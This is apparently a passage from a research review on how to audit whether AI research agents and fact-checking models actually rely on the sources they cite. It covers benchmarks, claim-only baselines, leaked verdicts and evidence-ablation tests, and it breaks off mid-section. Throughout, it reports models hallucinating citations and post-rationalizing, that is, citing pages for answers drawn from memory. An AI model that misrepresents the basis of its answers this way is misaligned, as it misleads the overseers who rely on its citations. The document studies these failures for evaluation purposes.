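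*DRACO* uses the term "citation quality" for something different again. Its 100 tasks come from real requests to Perplexity's research agent, which the company rewrote to remove personal details and make them more demanding. Each task has a list of about 39 criteria, of which about five concern citations, mostly whether the report cites the right primary documents. A language model decides which criteria the report meets. Each criterion has a weight, negative if it describes a fault, and the score is:

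score = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all the positive weights)

Scores below 0% count as 0%, and scores above 100% count as 100%. Suppose the citation criteria for a report on the jet engine gave 10 points for citing the defense bill and 5 for citing the roll call. A report that cited only the bill would score 10/15, or 67%, even if it gave the wrong sum for the engine, because that error would lower its score for factual accuracy instead.

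On this measure, research agents scored between 42.5% and 64.6%. Perplexity's agent came first, a result to treat with some caution because the company also designed the test. Scores also depend heavily on the choice of judge. Across all criteria, the top agent scored 70.5% with Gemini 3 Pro as judge and 50.4% with GPT-5.2, although both judges ranked it first.

### Medicine and law

Medical and legal sources are harder to check than news reports, because a lay reader may find the right words without knowing whether they apply.

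Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, tested seven language models on 800 medical questions. Their program, SourceCheckup, uses a language model to split each answer into statements and compare them with the cited sources, for a total of about 58,000 statement-source pairs. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by their sources. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one. Doctors independently assessed some of the material, and their judgments supported the program's results.

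In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested commercial legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which search databases of real cases and statutes. They put just over 200 legal questions to the tools and graded the answers by hand. They called an answer misgrounded if it cited a source for a key claim that the source did not support, and counted it as a hallucination if it was misgrounded or wrong about the law. The tools hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of questions. These rates include answers that were wrong about the law, so they don't measure citation failure alone.

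One of their examples shows why checking legal citations takes expertise. Lexis+ AI described the "undue burden" test for abortion laws from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* as current law. *Casey* does set out that test, but the Supreme Court overruled the case in 2022. A reader without legal training could open *Casey*, find the test and accept the answer, because the cited evidence leaves out the later decision.

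Newer studies include medicine and law but measure other things, such as whether cited links open. Rao and colleagues put questions from 32 fields to three models. On medical questions, 17.4% of the links cited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to open, compared with 7.1% for GPT-5.1 and 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate in mathematics was 4.0%.

In *DRACO*, the best overall scores were 90% for legal tasks and 80% for medical ones, but these scores cover accuracy, depth and presentation as well as citations. Neither study shows whether the failure rates in the earlier medical and legal audits have fallen.

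*DRACO* also gives an idea of how much work expert checking takes. The company recruited 26 specialists, including doctors and lawyers, to write the criteria. Drafting the criteria for one task took a specialist 45 to 60 minutes, even with a language model's help, and a second specialist then reviewed the draft. The language model that grades the reports can reuse the criteria for every system, but they apply only to those 100 tasks, so an overseer with a new medical question has no such list to use.

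### Tracing an error back through the agents

The audits above compare finished answers or reports with their sources or with a list of criteria. Hirsch and colleagues, in August 2026, also examined the material that passed between agents. They studied Nvidia's AI-Q, ModelScope's MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, the three highest-ranked open-source systems on the *DeepResearch Bench* leaderboard that May. Their method works backwards from the report:

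1. Find a sentence that needs a citation but has no cited page that supports it.
2. Search everything the orchestrator received for passages that support the sentence.
3. Check whether those passages have citations, and whether the orchestrator passed on the ones it needed.
4. If there is an error at this stage, blame the orchestrator and stop. Otherwise, repeat the test on the agent that wrote the passages, and continue until an error turns up or the trail reaches an original web page.

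A language model, GPT-5 mini, makes the judgments. It sorts errors into four types, which the jet engine can illustrate with invented notes:

| Error | Notes the agent received | Sentence it wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The bill contained $485 million for the engine (page A) | The bill contained $3 billion for the engine (page A) |
| Uncited input reliance | The manufacturers disputed the estimate (no source) | The manufacturers disputed the estimate (page C) |
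| Uncited output | 231 House members voted to keep the engine (page B) | 231 House members voted to keep the engine (no source) |
| Insufficient citations | The bill contained $485 million (page A); finishing the engine would cost $2.9 billion (page C) | The bill contained $485 million of the $2.9 billion needed (page A) |

Here, "hallucination" means a claim that the agent's input does not support. In one case, AI-Q's orchestrator made claims about a Japanese consumer study that were not in its notes, although the cited page discussed some of them. Hirsch and colleagues suspect that the model already knew about the subject. If so, the page supports some of the claims but did not influence them, as in post-rationalization.

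They ran the systems on 20 English tasks, with these results:

| System | Models | Citation recall | Errors traced to the orchestrator | Errors that were hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | GPT-5.2, with a small model for the research notes | 58.7% | 84.7% | About 31% |
| MS-Agent | GPT-5, with smaller models for earlier steps | 28.5% | 52.6% | About 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | The small model gpt-oss-20b throughout | 7.1% | 100% | 95% |

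The two systems with stronger models mostly lost or misplaced citations. MS-Agent, for example, sometimes cited its own internal notes, which a reader cannot open. TrajectoryKit mostly made things up, often by attaching a precise statistic to a source that did not contain it. Its reports still scored about as well as MS-Agent's for general quality, so an overseer could not assume that a well-written report had sound citations. Hirsch and colleagues think the strength of the models explains the difference, but they did not test this by running the same system with different models.

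They also sampled sentences from each agent, including ones that did not reach the final report. Agents that summarised one page at a time had error rates between 1% and 15%. In AI-Q, the error rate was 62% for search summaries that combined several pages and 71% for the researcher's notes.

AI-Q's orchestrator had an error rate of only 31%, but the method attributed 85% of the errors in the final reports to it. One reason is that many faulty notes never reach a report. Another is that the method checks the orchestrator first and stops at the first error it finds. If a researcher agent invents a figure and the orchestrator then drops the citation, the method attributes the error only to the orchestrator, so the 85% doesn't show that the earlier steps were sound.

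On 50 sentences from AI-Q, the judge chose the same label as human annotators only 76% of the time. The annotators, all graduate students, needed about ten minutes per sentence, and a third person settled their disagreements.

Hirsch and colleagues then tested two repairs to AI-Q on 50 tasks. The first replaced the researcher's notes with the original search excerpts, and the second added a sentence to the orchestrator's instructions telling it not to use information without citations.

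| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% |
| Original excerpts instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% |
| Added instruction | 69.6% | 91.0% |

The standard errors are three to four points for recall and two to three for precision, so the gains in recall could be partly or entirely due to chance. With the added instruction, dropped citations fell from 48% to 13% of the errors traced to the orchestrator. All citation errors together fell only from 70% to 60%, so the share of other citation errors rose.

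Some errors passed through several agents. In one AI-Q run, a search summary stated that a new US Space Force office would share its tracking data with civilian users, but this was in none of the retrieved pages. Two agents then passed the claim on, each reporting its input faithfully. The researcher repeated it and linked to two real articles. The orchestrator wrote, more cautiously, that there were plans to put the data into shared databases, and cited three articles.

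In another run, a researcher agent wrote that infrastructure made up roughly 6–7% of the assets of large investors linked to public pensions. It had found the figure in other documents but cited only an OECD report that did not support it. The orchestrator copied the figure and the citation into the final report. An overseer who opened the OECD report could see that the citation was wrong, but she would need the researcher's other documents, or some knowledge of pension funds, to tell whether the figure was wrong too.

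A claim could also change gradually. Under the judge's instructions, a sentence counts as fully supported if the source backs most of its information, so a small distortion at each step could pass every test. The final sentence might then say something quite different from the original page, and tracing it back to that page would not identify any agent as responsible.

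## Dataset tests: predicting verdicts without evidence, or from pages that already state them

Researchers in automated fact-checking can easily test whether a model needs its sources, which an audit can't reveal. They withhold the evidence and count how often the model still returns the right verdict.

The usual form of the test is the claim-only baseline. Researchers train one model on claims and their verdicts, and another on the same claims together with the evidence. They also work out the majority baseline, which is the score for always giving the commonest verdict. If the claim-only model beats the majority baseline by a wide margin, something other than the evidence gives the verdict away. If the model with evidence then does no better than the claim-only model, its accuracy is no sign that it used the evidence. (It may still have used it, since the two models can be right about different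 claims.)

### Phrases that give the verdict away

The best-known result comes from the FEVER dataset, whose annotators altered some of the claims to make them false. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on the claims alone. It chose the correct label from three options 61.7% of the time, while always choosing the most common label would have scored 33.3%. The leading system in FEVER's public competition read the evidence as well and scored only about eight points higher than BERT.

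To find out how BERT managed this, Schuster and colleagues looked for two-word phrases that go with a particular label. For a phrase *w* and a label *l*, they calculated local mutual information:

LMI(*w*, *l*) = *p*(*w*, *l*) × log [ *p*(*l* | *w*) / *p*(*l*) ]

The logarithm is large when the label is much more common among claims with the phrase than among claims in general. Multiplying by *p*(*w*, *l*), the frequency of the phrase and label together, keeps rare phrases off the top of the list. For the label *refuted*, the top phrases were mostly negations. In the training data, 83% of claims with "did not" and 88% of those with "failed to" were labelled *refuted*, and both figures were higher in the data used for testing. Annotators who needed a false claim had often just negated a true one. The claim that Labor Day is "incapable of" honouring workers, which caused the system of Pavlíček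 and colleagues to err, is a FEVER claim of this kind.

Such a cue can mislead a model. The claim that the tennis player Simona Halep "failed to ever win a Wimbledon title" was true until July 2019, when she won the title. A model that relied on that cue would have answered *refuted* even while the claim was true.

Schuster and colleagues then built a test set in which the claim alone is useless. For each original pair of claim and evidence, they wrote a second pair stating a contrary fact, and then swapped the evidence between the two:

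| Claim | Evidence | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Tim Roth is an English actor | Roth is an English actor and director (original) | Supported |
| Tim Roth is an American actor | Roth is an American actor and director (invented) | Supported |
| Tim Roth is an English actor | Roth is an American actor and director (invented) | Refuted |
| Tim Roth is an American actor | Roth is an English actor and director (original) | Refuted |

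Every claim appears once with each label, so a model that sees only the claim can do no better than chance. Three models that read the evidence scored between 81% and 86% on ordinary FEVER claims with these two labels, but between 56% and 59% on the new pairs. Giving less weight to the telltale phrases during training raised the scores of two of the models by just over three points.

Negations may not explain the whole fall. Half of the evidence is invented, and a model that has already learned that Roth is English may reject a sentence that describes him as American. Schuster and colleagues doubt that such knowledge accounts for much of the claim-only result, because a simpler model still scored 54.1% when they replaced its pretrained word representations with random ones. Whether the models relied on negations or prior knowledge, they were not relying on the evidence.

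### Other datasets, and newer models

Later datasets have weaker cues. For *FEVEROUS*, Aly, Guo and colleagues (2021) monitored the link between words and verdicts while their annotators wrote 87,026 claims about Wikipedia text and tables. Thorne, Glockner and colleagues (2021) turned people's search questions into claims, changing the wording as little as possible, for *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs*, the first version of a dataset now known as AmbiFC. *X-FACT* (Gupta and Srikumar, 2021) contains 31,189 claims in 25 languages, collected from fact-checking websites.

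| Dataset | Measure | Majority baseline | Claim only |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | Accuracy, three labels | 33.3% | 61.7% |
| FEVEROUS | Accuracy, three labels | 56% | 58% |
| AmbiFC, first version | Accuracy, three labels | 60.5% | 62.2% |
| X-FACT | F1, seven labels | 6.9 | 38.2 |

In FEVEROUS and AmbiFC, the claim alone is a very weak predictor of the verdict. Models given the relevant Wikipedia section reached about 75% on AmbiFC, so the evidence helped.

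The X-FACT result is closer to FEVER's. Given only the claim, Gupta and Srikumar's model had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 38.2. Adding the short snippets that Google displays for its top five results raised the score to 38.9, while adding randomly chosen snippets lowered it to 37.5. The real snippets therefore helped very little, partly because many lacked the necessary information. In a manual check of 100 Hindi claims, 45% of snippets contained enough information to settle the claim, whereas the full pages would have been enough for 83% of the claims. The largest gain on the main test set came from combining the snippets with details such as the speaker and the name of the fact-checking website, which raised the score to 41.9.

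All these models are very small by 2026 standards, and they learned the cues by training on thousands of claims from the same dataset. A current language model is usually only prompted, so it has less opportunity to learn cues specific to one dataset, but it has far more world knowledge.

Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, repeated the claim-only test with Qwen3-14B on 2,554 real-world claims from AVeriTeC. The model classified 71.0% of them correctly, only three points above the majority baseline. When they replaced the names of people, places and organisations with placeholders, accuracy dropped by just three points, but the share of true claims labelled true fell from 42% to 13%. For example, the model rated the claim that Russia had developed a new COVID-19 vaccine as certainly true with the names included and certainly false without them.

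Lu and Setiawan conclude that the model was recalling how events turned out, and that this did not show in overall accuracy because most of the claims were false. That is plausible, but masking names also removes most of what a claim asserts. Nobody could verify that an unnamed country has developed a vaccine against an unnamed disease, and *false* is a sensible guess when two thirds of the claims in the dataset are false. The test does show that a model can reach some correct verdicts from parametric knowledge without any evidence, which makes post-rationalization possible.

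### Leaked evidence

A model can also read its evidence closely without checking the claim. If researchers build a dataset from published fact-checks and collect evidence for each claim with a search engine, the results often include the fact-check itself, so the model can copy the verdict.

Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, call evidence "leaked" if it contains information that existed only after someone had verified the claim. They studied MultiFC, a large dataset of claims from 26 fact-checking organisations with snippets from Google. Using web addresses and telltale phrases, they detected leaks for 69.7% of its misinformation claims. They then read the snippets for 100 of the remaining claims and found leaks for 32.

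Excluding the fact-checkers' own websites does not remove every page that states the verdict, because other sites repeat their findings. For example, MultiFC includes the claim that the country singer Merle Haggard left his entire estate to an LGBT group. A Pinterest page reveals the verdict by introducing the claim with the words "Fake news reports that".

To measure the effect, Glockner and colleagues trained BERT to predict the verdict from the snippets alone, then compared this evidence-only baseline with a version that was also given the claim. The figures below are micro F1, which here equals the percentage of correct verdicts.

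| Test claims | Evidence only | Claim and evidence |
|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact, leak detected | 59.2% | 59.3% |
| PolitiFact, no leak detected | 23.0% | 25.9% |
| Snopes, leak detected | 67.6% | 68.7% |
| Snopes, no leak detected | 53.7% | 57.2% |

On PolitiFact claims with a detected leak, the model predicted verdicts equally well with or without seeing the claim. On claims without a detected leak, it got less than half as many right. The drop is smaller on Snopes, where so many claims are false that guessing *false* works well. Claims with and without leaks also differ in their mix of verdicts, but the effect remained when Glockner and colleagues tested the same claims with leaked and then with unleaked snippets.

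One remedy is to keep the fact-check and delete its conclusion. Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, took fact-checking articles in four languages and had GPT-4o-mini remove every sentence that named a verdict, quoted the fact-checker's conclusion or strongly implied that the claim was true or false. With the remaining text as evidence, Llama 3.1 8B scored 80% in English, 71% in German, 25% in Greek and 18% in Romanian. These scores are hard to interpret because only *refuted* counted as correct, so a model that always gave that answer would have scored 100%. The stripped articles were also written by someone who knew the verdict and had already selected the relevant documents. Selecting those documents is a large part of the research in a slow judgment.

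Another remedy is to filter the evidence by date. Lu and Setiawan removed fact-checking sites from the AVeriTeC evidence, dated the remaining pages, and kept only those from before the claim. Accuracy was 78.2% with these pages and 84.4% with all of them. They attribute about half of the gap to hindsight. The rest arises because the filter also excluded many pages with no recoverable date, which left some claims with little or no evidence. On a second dataset, QuanTemp++, later pages made almost no difference, but only 4.1% of its evidence was newer than the claim.

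Publication dates matter even when no page states a verdict, because the right verdict can change. In 2020, Facebook removed posts that said COVID-19 was made in a laboratory, but it allowed them again in May 2021 after the hypothesis had gained serious attention. A prediction of what a careful person would have concluded in 2020 should not draw on articles from 2021.

### Different documents, similar verdicts

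If a few decisive pages determine the verdict, changing many of the others should have little effect. The results of an experiment with HerO, a fact-checking system built from openly available language models, fit this pattern but could also have other explanations. HerO has a model write an imaginary fact-check of the claim, then searches for documents that resemble it. Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, told the model to write this text to support the claim, refute it or give both sides. They ran each version on 500 AVeriTeC claims, using Llama 3.1 8B at every step.

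The instructions changed the search results considerably but hardly changed the verdicts. For any two versions, 44% to 58% of the documents in their combined results appeared in only one version's results. The original system judged 28.4% of claims *supported* and 66.8% *refuted*. The instruction for supportive texts shifted four percentage points from *refuted* to *supported*, and the other two instructions changed no verdict's share by more than one point.

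Bakke and Heggelund describe the verdict step as remarkably robust, but their figures are for the overall share of each verdict. If ten claims switch from *supported* to *refuted* and ten others switch from *refuted* to *supported*, the shares stay the same. For the one claim they trace in detail, the original system and the three variants returned three different verdicts.

They suggest that the model may focus on a few key passages, or that the documents may contain much the same information. A leaked page that turned up in every version's results would have the same effect, and fact-checking sites were among the sources. Parametric knowledge is a less likely explanation, because when Llama judged the claims without documents, it answered *not enough evidence* for 47% of them and agreed with the full system on only 31%. Researchers would have to remove evidence and track the verdict on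 each claim separately to decide between these explanations.

### Looking up PolitiFact's rating

PolitiFact's ratings are the closest thing to a large public collection of slow judgments. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 15 language models could predict them. The models, all from 2024 and early 2025, judged more than 6,000 claims on PolitiFact's six-point scale and could also answer *not enough information*. The study scored them by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the six ratings, which runs from 0 to 1.

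Standard models without search scored only about 0.1 to 0.3, although their training data probably included many of PolitiFact's articles. Models with built-in reasoning did little better. Web search improved scores only moderately, even though PolitiFact's article on each claim was available online.

DeVerna and colleagues then gave the models summaries from a database of 24,451 PolitiFact articles. GPT-4o's score rose to 0.90, and the average improvement across all the models was 233%. But each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the database included the article on the claim being checked, so the models had to find the right summary and copy its label. This is a good result for a tool that looks up existing fact-checks, but it offers little support for the idea that curated context makes models reliable at fact-checking.

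*The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models* (2023) describes a stricter test, in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each judged 3,000 PolitiFact claims, 500 for each rating, with and without Google. The researchers removed PolitiFact's pages from the search results, but some of its verdicts probably still appeared in results from other websites. According to DeVerna and colleagues, search improved the models' true-or-false judgments, but their accuracy on individual ratings ranged from 0% to 86%.

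### Should a predictor be allowed to look up the answer?

Copying a verdict is a failure in a system meant to check facts, but it may be the right thing to do in a system meant to predict verdicts. The best evidence of how PolitiFact rated Zaccaria's statement about the jet engine is Emery's article, which gives the rating. A predictor that ignored the article and tried to work out the rating from the defense bill and the roll call would do more work and make more mistakes.

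The article is also relevant to predicting what a Rhode Island voter would conclude. If she spends an afternoon researching the statement, she will probably find the article, and it may well influence her judgment. Hiding it from the predictor would then hide one of the causes of that judgment. Glockner and colleagues themselves consider existing fact-checks highly valuable for recognising claims that someone has already checked.

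A copied verdict also passes most citation tests. Emery's article supports the rating, the predictor took the rating from it, and without the article the predictor might well have answered differently. The overseer can confirm in a minute that Emery rated the statement Barely True, but she doesn't learn whether the predictor could have judged the evidence on its own.

That matters because people mainly need predictions for questions that nobody has researched yet. A new question has no fact-check, and there may be no other page that settles it. Glockner and colleagues examined how professionals had refuted 75 false claims. The professionals had found evidence that directly contradicted the claim in only 20 cases. In 49 cases they had to trace the claim to its source and show that the source was unreliable or did not justify it. One such claim was that half a million sharks could be killed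 to make the COVID-19 vaccine. Before the fact-check, probably no one had written a page denying this, because no one had a reason to. The fact-checkers refuted it by showing that it rested on the false assumption that the vaccines contained squalene, an oil from sharks' livers.

The gap in performance between PolitiFact claims with and without leaks suggests that a predictor's record on old questions can greatly overstate how well it will do on new ones. An overseer who knew only that record would trust the predictor's verdicts on new claims far too much.

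Developers could report two scores, one for questions that someone has already answered in public and one for new questions. The first would allow every page. The second would require judgments made after the model's training ended and a search collection with no pages published after those judgments. Researchers could collect such judgments from individual people, whose conclusions are rarely published. They would have to choose questions that no fact-checker had covered, and each judgment could take hours.

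## Experiments that remove or alter the evidence: does the verdict change?

A claim-only baseline shows that a model could have reached a verdict without its sources, but not whether it needed them for a particular claim. To find out, researchers change the evidence for a claim, run the same model again and compare the two verdicts. This requires control over what the model reads, which users of a commercial product rarely have.

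### Deleting what the model cites

Deng and colleagues call their version of this experiment Fact-Ablated Evaluation. (Ablation means removing part of a model's input to see whether its output changes.) It starts with a claim and a document that contains the evidence:

1. The model reads both, returns a verdict and cites the sentences that justify it.
2. A program deletes those sentences from the document.
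3. The model judges the claim again from what is left and cites new sentences.
4. The program deletes those too, and so on until the model has judged the claim four more times.

In one example, the claim is that Queen is a British rock band formed in London, and a sentence in the document states this. Without that sentence, Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, should have answered *not enough information*. It still answered *supported* and cited a different sentence that did not establish the claim.

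The test uses only claims whose correct label is *supported* or *refuted*. Let *a*₀ be the model's accuracy with the full document and *a*₁ to *a*₄ its accuracy after each round of deletion, always measured against the original label. There are three scores:

- immediate sensitivity = 1 − *a*₁ / *a*₀
- end-state retention = 1 − *a*₄ / *a*₀
- ideal offset = 1 − (*a*₁ + *a*₂ + *a*₃ + *a*₄) / 4

Deng and colleagues report all three scores as percentages, and 100 is ideal for each. The second score has a confusing name, because a high value means that the model retained little of its accuracy.

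Llama 3.1 8B, for example, was right about 83.08% of FEVER claims with the full document and had an immediate sensitivity of 43.79. The first deletion removed every sentence it had cited, and its accuracy fell to 83.08% × (1 − 0.4379), or 46.7%, which is still more than half of its original accuracy.

The table shows the results on FEVER. The accuracies after deletion were calculated from the scores in the same way. The last two rows are for versions of Llama 3.1 8B that Deng and colleagues trained further.

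| Model | Accuracy with full document | Immediate sensitivity | Accuracy after one deletion | Accuracy after four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1% | 43.8 | 46.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.2% | 54.9 | 39.3% | 19.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 83.2% | 67.0 | 27.5% | 3.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.8% | 75.2 | 20.1% | 1.3% |
| Llama, ordinary fine-tuning | 96.2% | 10.8 | 85.8% | 85.6% |
| Llama, trained with REAL | 95.7% | 99.1 | 0.9% | Under 0.1% |

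Deng and colleagues conclude that off-the-shelf models rely more on parametric knowledge than on the evidence, but their figures don't support this for every model. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite lost three quarters of its accuracy after one deletion and nearly all of it after four.

The ideal offset can also mislead because it doesn't adjust for initial accuracy. On Climate-FEVER, a set of claims about the climate, Gemini got a better offset than GPT-4o-mini (94.1 against 92.8), although its immediate sensitivity was slightly lower. Gemini was initially right about only 49% of the claims, compared with 65% for GPT-4o-mini, so it had less accuracy that could remain and lower its score.

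All three scores track correct verdicts, so they provide little information about whether a wrong verdict depends on its evidence. An overseer needs to know that too, because if the model misread a page, she can find the mistake by reading the page, but if the mistake came from the model's training, the page may contain no trace of it.

### Accuracy and dependence can come apart

The two trained versions of Llama had immediate sensitivities of 10.75 and 99.06, a difference that ordinary accuracy would not have revealed, since they scored nearly the same on FEVER (96.18% and 95.66%).

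For the ordinary version, Deng and colleagues fine-tuned the model on FEVER claims, each with its full document, the correct label and the sentences that justify it. Their own method, REAL (Rigorous Evidence Ablation Learning), uses each claim twice. Let *c* be the claim, *S* the document, *E*\* the sentences that settle the claim and *l*\* the correct label. Training minimises:

−log *P*(*l*\*, *E*\* | *c*, *S*) − log *P*(*not enough information*, no citations | *c*, *S* without *E*\*)

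The first term rewards the right verdict and citations when the evidence is present, and the second rewards abstaining when it is missing. For the claim about Queen, the model learns to answer *supported* when given the full document and *not enough information* when the sentence about the band's origin is removed.

Deng and colleagues left out all the claims labelled *not enough information*, so the ordinary version never had a reason to abstain. Its low sensitivity may be partly because it had stopped using that answer. But guessing between the other two answers would hardly produce 86% accuracy without the cited sentences. The model must have drawn on parametric knowledge, on wording in FEVER's claims that hints at the label, or on evidence still in the document.

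REAL's score on FEVER is also less surprising than it looks, because the test closely resembles the training. Its results on other datasets are stronger evidence that the sensitivity carries over. Without further training, the model had an immediate sensitivity of 92 on SciFact (claims checked against research abstracts), 93 on Check-COVID and 96 on Climate-FEVER.

Deng and colleagues write that these gains do not reduce fact-checking performance. That is true compared with the untrained Llama, but on Climate-FEVER the REAL model judged 74.86% of claims correctly, against 84.45% for the ordinary fine-tuned model. REAL did better on a stricter measure that also requires at least one correct evidence sentence (68.69% against 61.85%).

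However, REAL also adds to the annotations. Three language models look for evidence that the human annotators missed, and a majority vote decides which sentences to add. A version with these extra annotations but no training on deleted evidence scored 84.79% for accuracy and 74.86% on the stricter measure. So the better annotations explain the gain in citations, and training the model to abstain lowered accuracy by ten points. In the same comparison, accuracy fell by 0.4 points on FEVER and about two points each on SciFact and Check-COVID.

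The test counts every abstention as an error because *not enough information* is never the correct answer. Some of the lost points may come from claims where abstaining was reasonable. Climate-FEVER also supplies isolated sentences from several articles, so a model may need background knowledge to connect them. An overseer would have to choose between a model that gives more correct verdicts and one that abstains when the evidence is removed.

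### When other evidence is left

Suppose a fact-checking model rejects the claim that Langevin voted to spend $3 billion on the jet engine, citing a news report that gives the sum as $485 million. A researcher then deletes the report but leaves the text of the defense bill among the documents. The model can reasonably keep its verdict and cite the bill instead. Its immediate sensitivity on that claim would then be zero, the same as for a model that ignored both documents.

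This redundancy problem affects every test that deletes evidence. Deng and colleagues list it as a limitation and also note that low sensitivity can mean the model cited the wrong sentences. On FEVER, Llama's citations included only 69% of the evidence sentences that annotators marked, so the rest were still in the document after the first deletion.

The later rounds help estimate how much this matters. A model's parametric knowledge does not change between rounds, so any accuracy lost between the first and fourth cannot have come from that knowledge alone. On SciFact, the untrained Llama's accuracy was 83% with the full abstract, 43% after one deletion and under 6% after four. Most of the accuracy left after the first deletion therefore depended in some way on the remaining text. The model may have used other evidence in that text, or it may have answered from memory only while there was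 a plausible sentence to cite.

On FEVER, Llama's accuracy was still 27% after all four rounds. This figure is a better estimate than 47% for how often Llama could do without the evidence, but it still doesn't measure memory, because nobody checked whether the remaining sentences settled the claim. Llama could have stayed correct through all four rounds by citing irrelevant sentences while the decisive one stayed in the document.

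Deng and colleagues also looked for signs of memory use in Llama's internal activity. They compared its activity just before it answered with its activity when it judged the claim without a document. As they deleted sentences, the activity moved towards the no-document state on three of the four datasets. They interpreted this as a return to parametric knowledge. But deleting sentences also makes the input more like one with no document, so some movement in that direction would be expected whatever the model relies on. The REAL model's activity moved less, which suggests that the change in input is not the whole explanation.

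A better way to rule out redundancy is to have people read what is left after the evidence is removed and confirm that it doesn't settle the claim. This is slow but practical for a few hundred claims. Researchers can also build the packet themselves, so that they know where the evidence is.

### Withholding all the annotated evidence

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, built packets of at least eight passages for each of 300 real-world claims from AVeriTeC. One packet mixed the questions and answers that annotators had written about the claim with passages written for other claims. A second contained only passages written for other claims, chosen because they shared words with the claim. The judges were two versions of the open model Qwen 3.5, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, which were prompted to use only the packet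 and not to fill gaps from memory.

| Judge | Decided with the evidence | Decided without it | Gave the same decided verdict both times | Matched the reference label without the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B | 203 | 43 | 33 | 27 |
| 27B | 146 | 21 | 17 | 17 |

A judge "decided" if it returned any verdict other than *not enough information*. With the evidence, the 9B judge decided in 203 cases, and 33 of those verdicts (16%) stayed the same without it. For the 27B judge, 17 of 146 verdicts (12%) stayed the same. These rates are low compared with Deng and colleagues' test, in which Llama kept 56% of its accuracy after one deletion. The models, claims and instructions all differ between the tests, but the gap is what one would expect if much of Llama's result came from evidence that remained after the deletion.

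When the judges still reached a verdict without the evidence, it matched the reference label in 63% of cases for the 9B judge and 81% for the 27B judge. Two versions of a multi-role procedure that checks quotations decided 38 and 25 claims, with match rates between 63% and 81%. Arbitrary decisions would have matched about a third of the time, since 35% of the claims were supported and 35% refuted. The judges may have used answers from their training, although they were instructed not to. Pavlíček and colleagues point out that some of the substitute passages may also have been relevant, because they came from claims on related topics.

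The larger judge (27B) was more reluctant to decide even when the evidence was present, so the table does not necessarily show that it depends more on evidence. Of the 105 claims whose correct label was *supported*, the 27B judge got 44 right and the 9B judge got 72. One claim named two men who had thrown bacon at a mosque and said that they had received eight-month sentences. The packet reported the incident and the sentences but not the names. The 9B judge accepted this as support, as the annotators did, while the 27B judge abstained.

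Comparing odds separates a judge's general tendency to abstain from its sensitivity to the evidence. The odds that the 9B judge would decide were 203 to 97 with the evidence and 43 to 257 without it, so withholding the evidence divided the odds by 12.5. For the 27B judge, the factor was 12.6. By this measure, the two judges were equally sensitive to whether the evidence was present, but the 27B judge had a higher threshold for deciding.

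Verdicts also change for reasons unrelated to the evidence. When the 9B judge read each packet five times with the passages in different orders, its five verdicts agreed on only 200 of the 300 claims. In their study of where errors arise, Pavlíček and colleagues found that even an identical request could receive a different verdict. If deleting a passage changes the verdict on a single claim, that is therefore weak evidence that the verdict depended on the passage. A researcher should first run the model several times on the full packet, then delete some uncited passages to see how often that alone changes the verdict.

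### Changing a fact instead of deleting it

Another way to handle redundant evidence is to keep every passage but change the same fact in all of them. If the model repeats the false version, it used the passages, and if it gives the true one, it used its memory. Extra copies of the evidence don't affect this test as long as the researcher finds and changes them all.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, applied this method to answers to factual questions, mostly by changing years. They tested five sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model and one version of Llama 3.1. The models gave the original value in 1.2% to 15.7% of the cases that could be decided, and must have relied on memory in those cases.

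Leftover facts distorted the results of their first attempt because they had changed the passages but not the titles above them. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" might now give the year as 2029, and a model that answered "2016" from the title would count as answering from memory. For 31% to 95% of the cases first attributed to memory, depending on the model, a title or the question still contained the true value. Correcting this roughly halved the measured rates.

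Abbas and colleagues also tested how well deletion identifies answers that came from memory. They deleted one passage at a time and measured how much less likely the model's answer became. The probability that this method would rank a randomly chosen memory-based answer above one based on the passages was between 0.54 and 0.67, where chance would give 0.5. Their explanation is that deleting a passage does not force the model to choose between two values. When another passage or the model's memory supplies the same value, the answer stays likely whichever source it came from.

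They also tested whether a model that can answer correctly without passages keeps that answer when given altered ones. Qwen 2.5 7B gave the correct value without passages in 220 cases, but in 191 of these it followed the altered passages when it had them. So a high score on a claim-only test does not mean that the model will ignore its evidence.

Substitution can fail when the false value is so implausible that the model rejects it, because the test then measures resistance to strange evidence. The 7B model answered from memory 4.6% of the time when the false year was two to five years off, and 16.3% when it was more than a century off. About a quarter of the 14B model's answers gave the false value but also included the true one and a note that the source seemed wrong. Substitution also requires a specific fact that can be changed, and many verdicts on political claims depend on how several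 facts fit together.

### Right and wrong verdicts under pressure

A verdict that follows a false document depends on its evidence but is wrong. Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) account for this in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* with a test called PAVE (Prior-Aware Verifier Evaluation). The test first has a model judge each claim several times from memory, without evidence. If the verdicts all agree, the model counts as confident, and otherwise as uncertain. This gives four possible states for each claim: confident and right, confident and wrong, uncertain and right, or uncertain and wrong.

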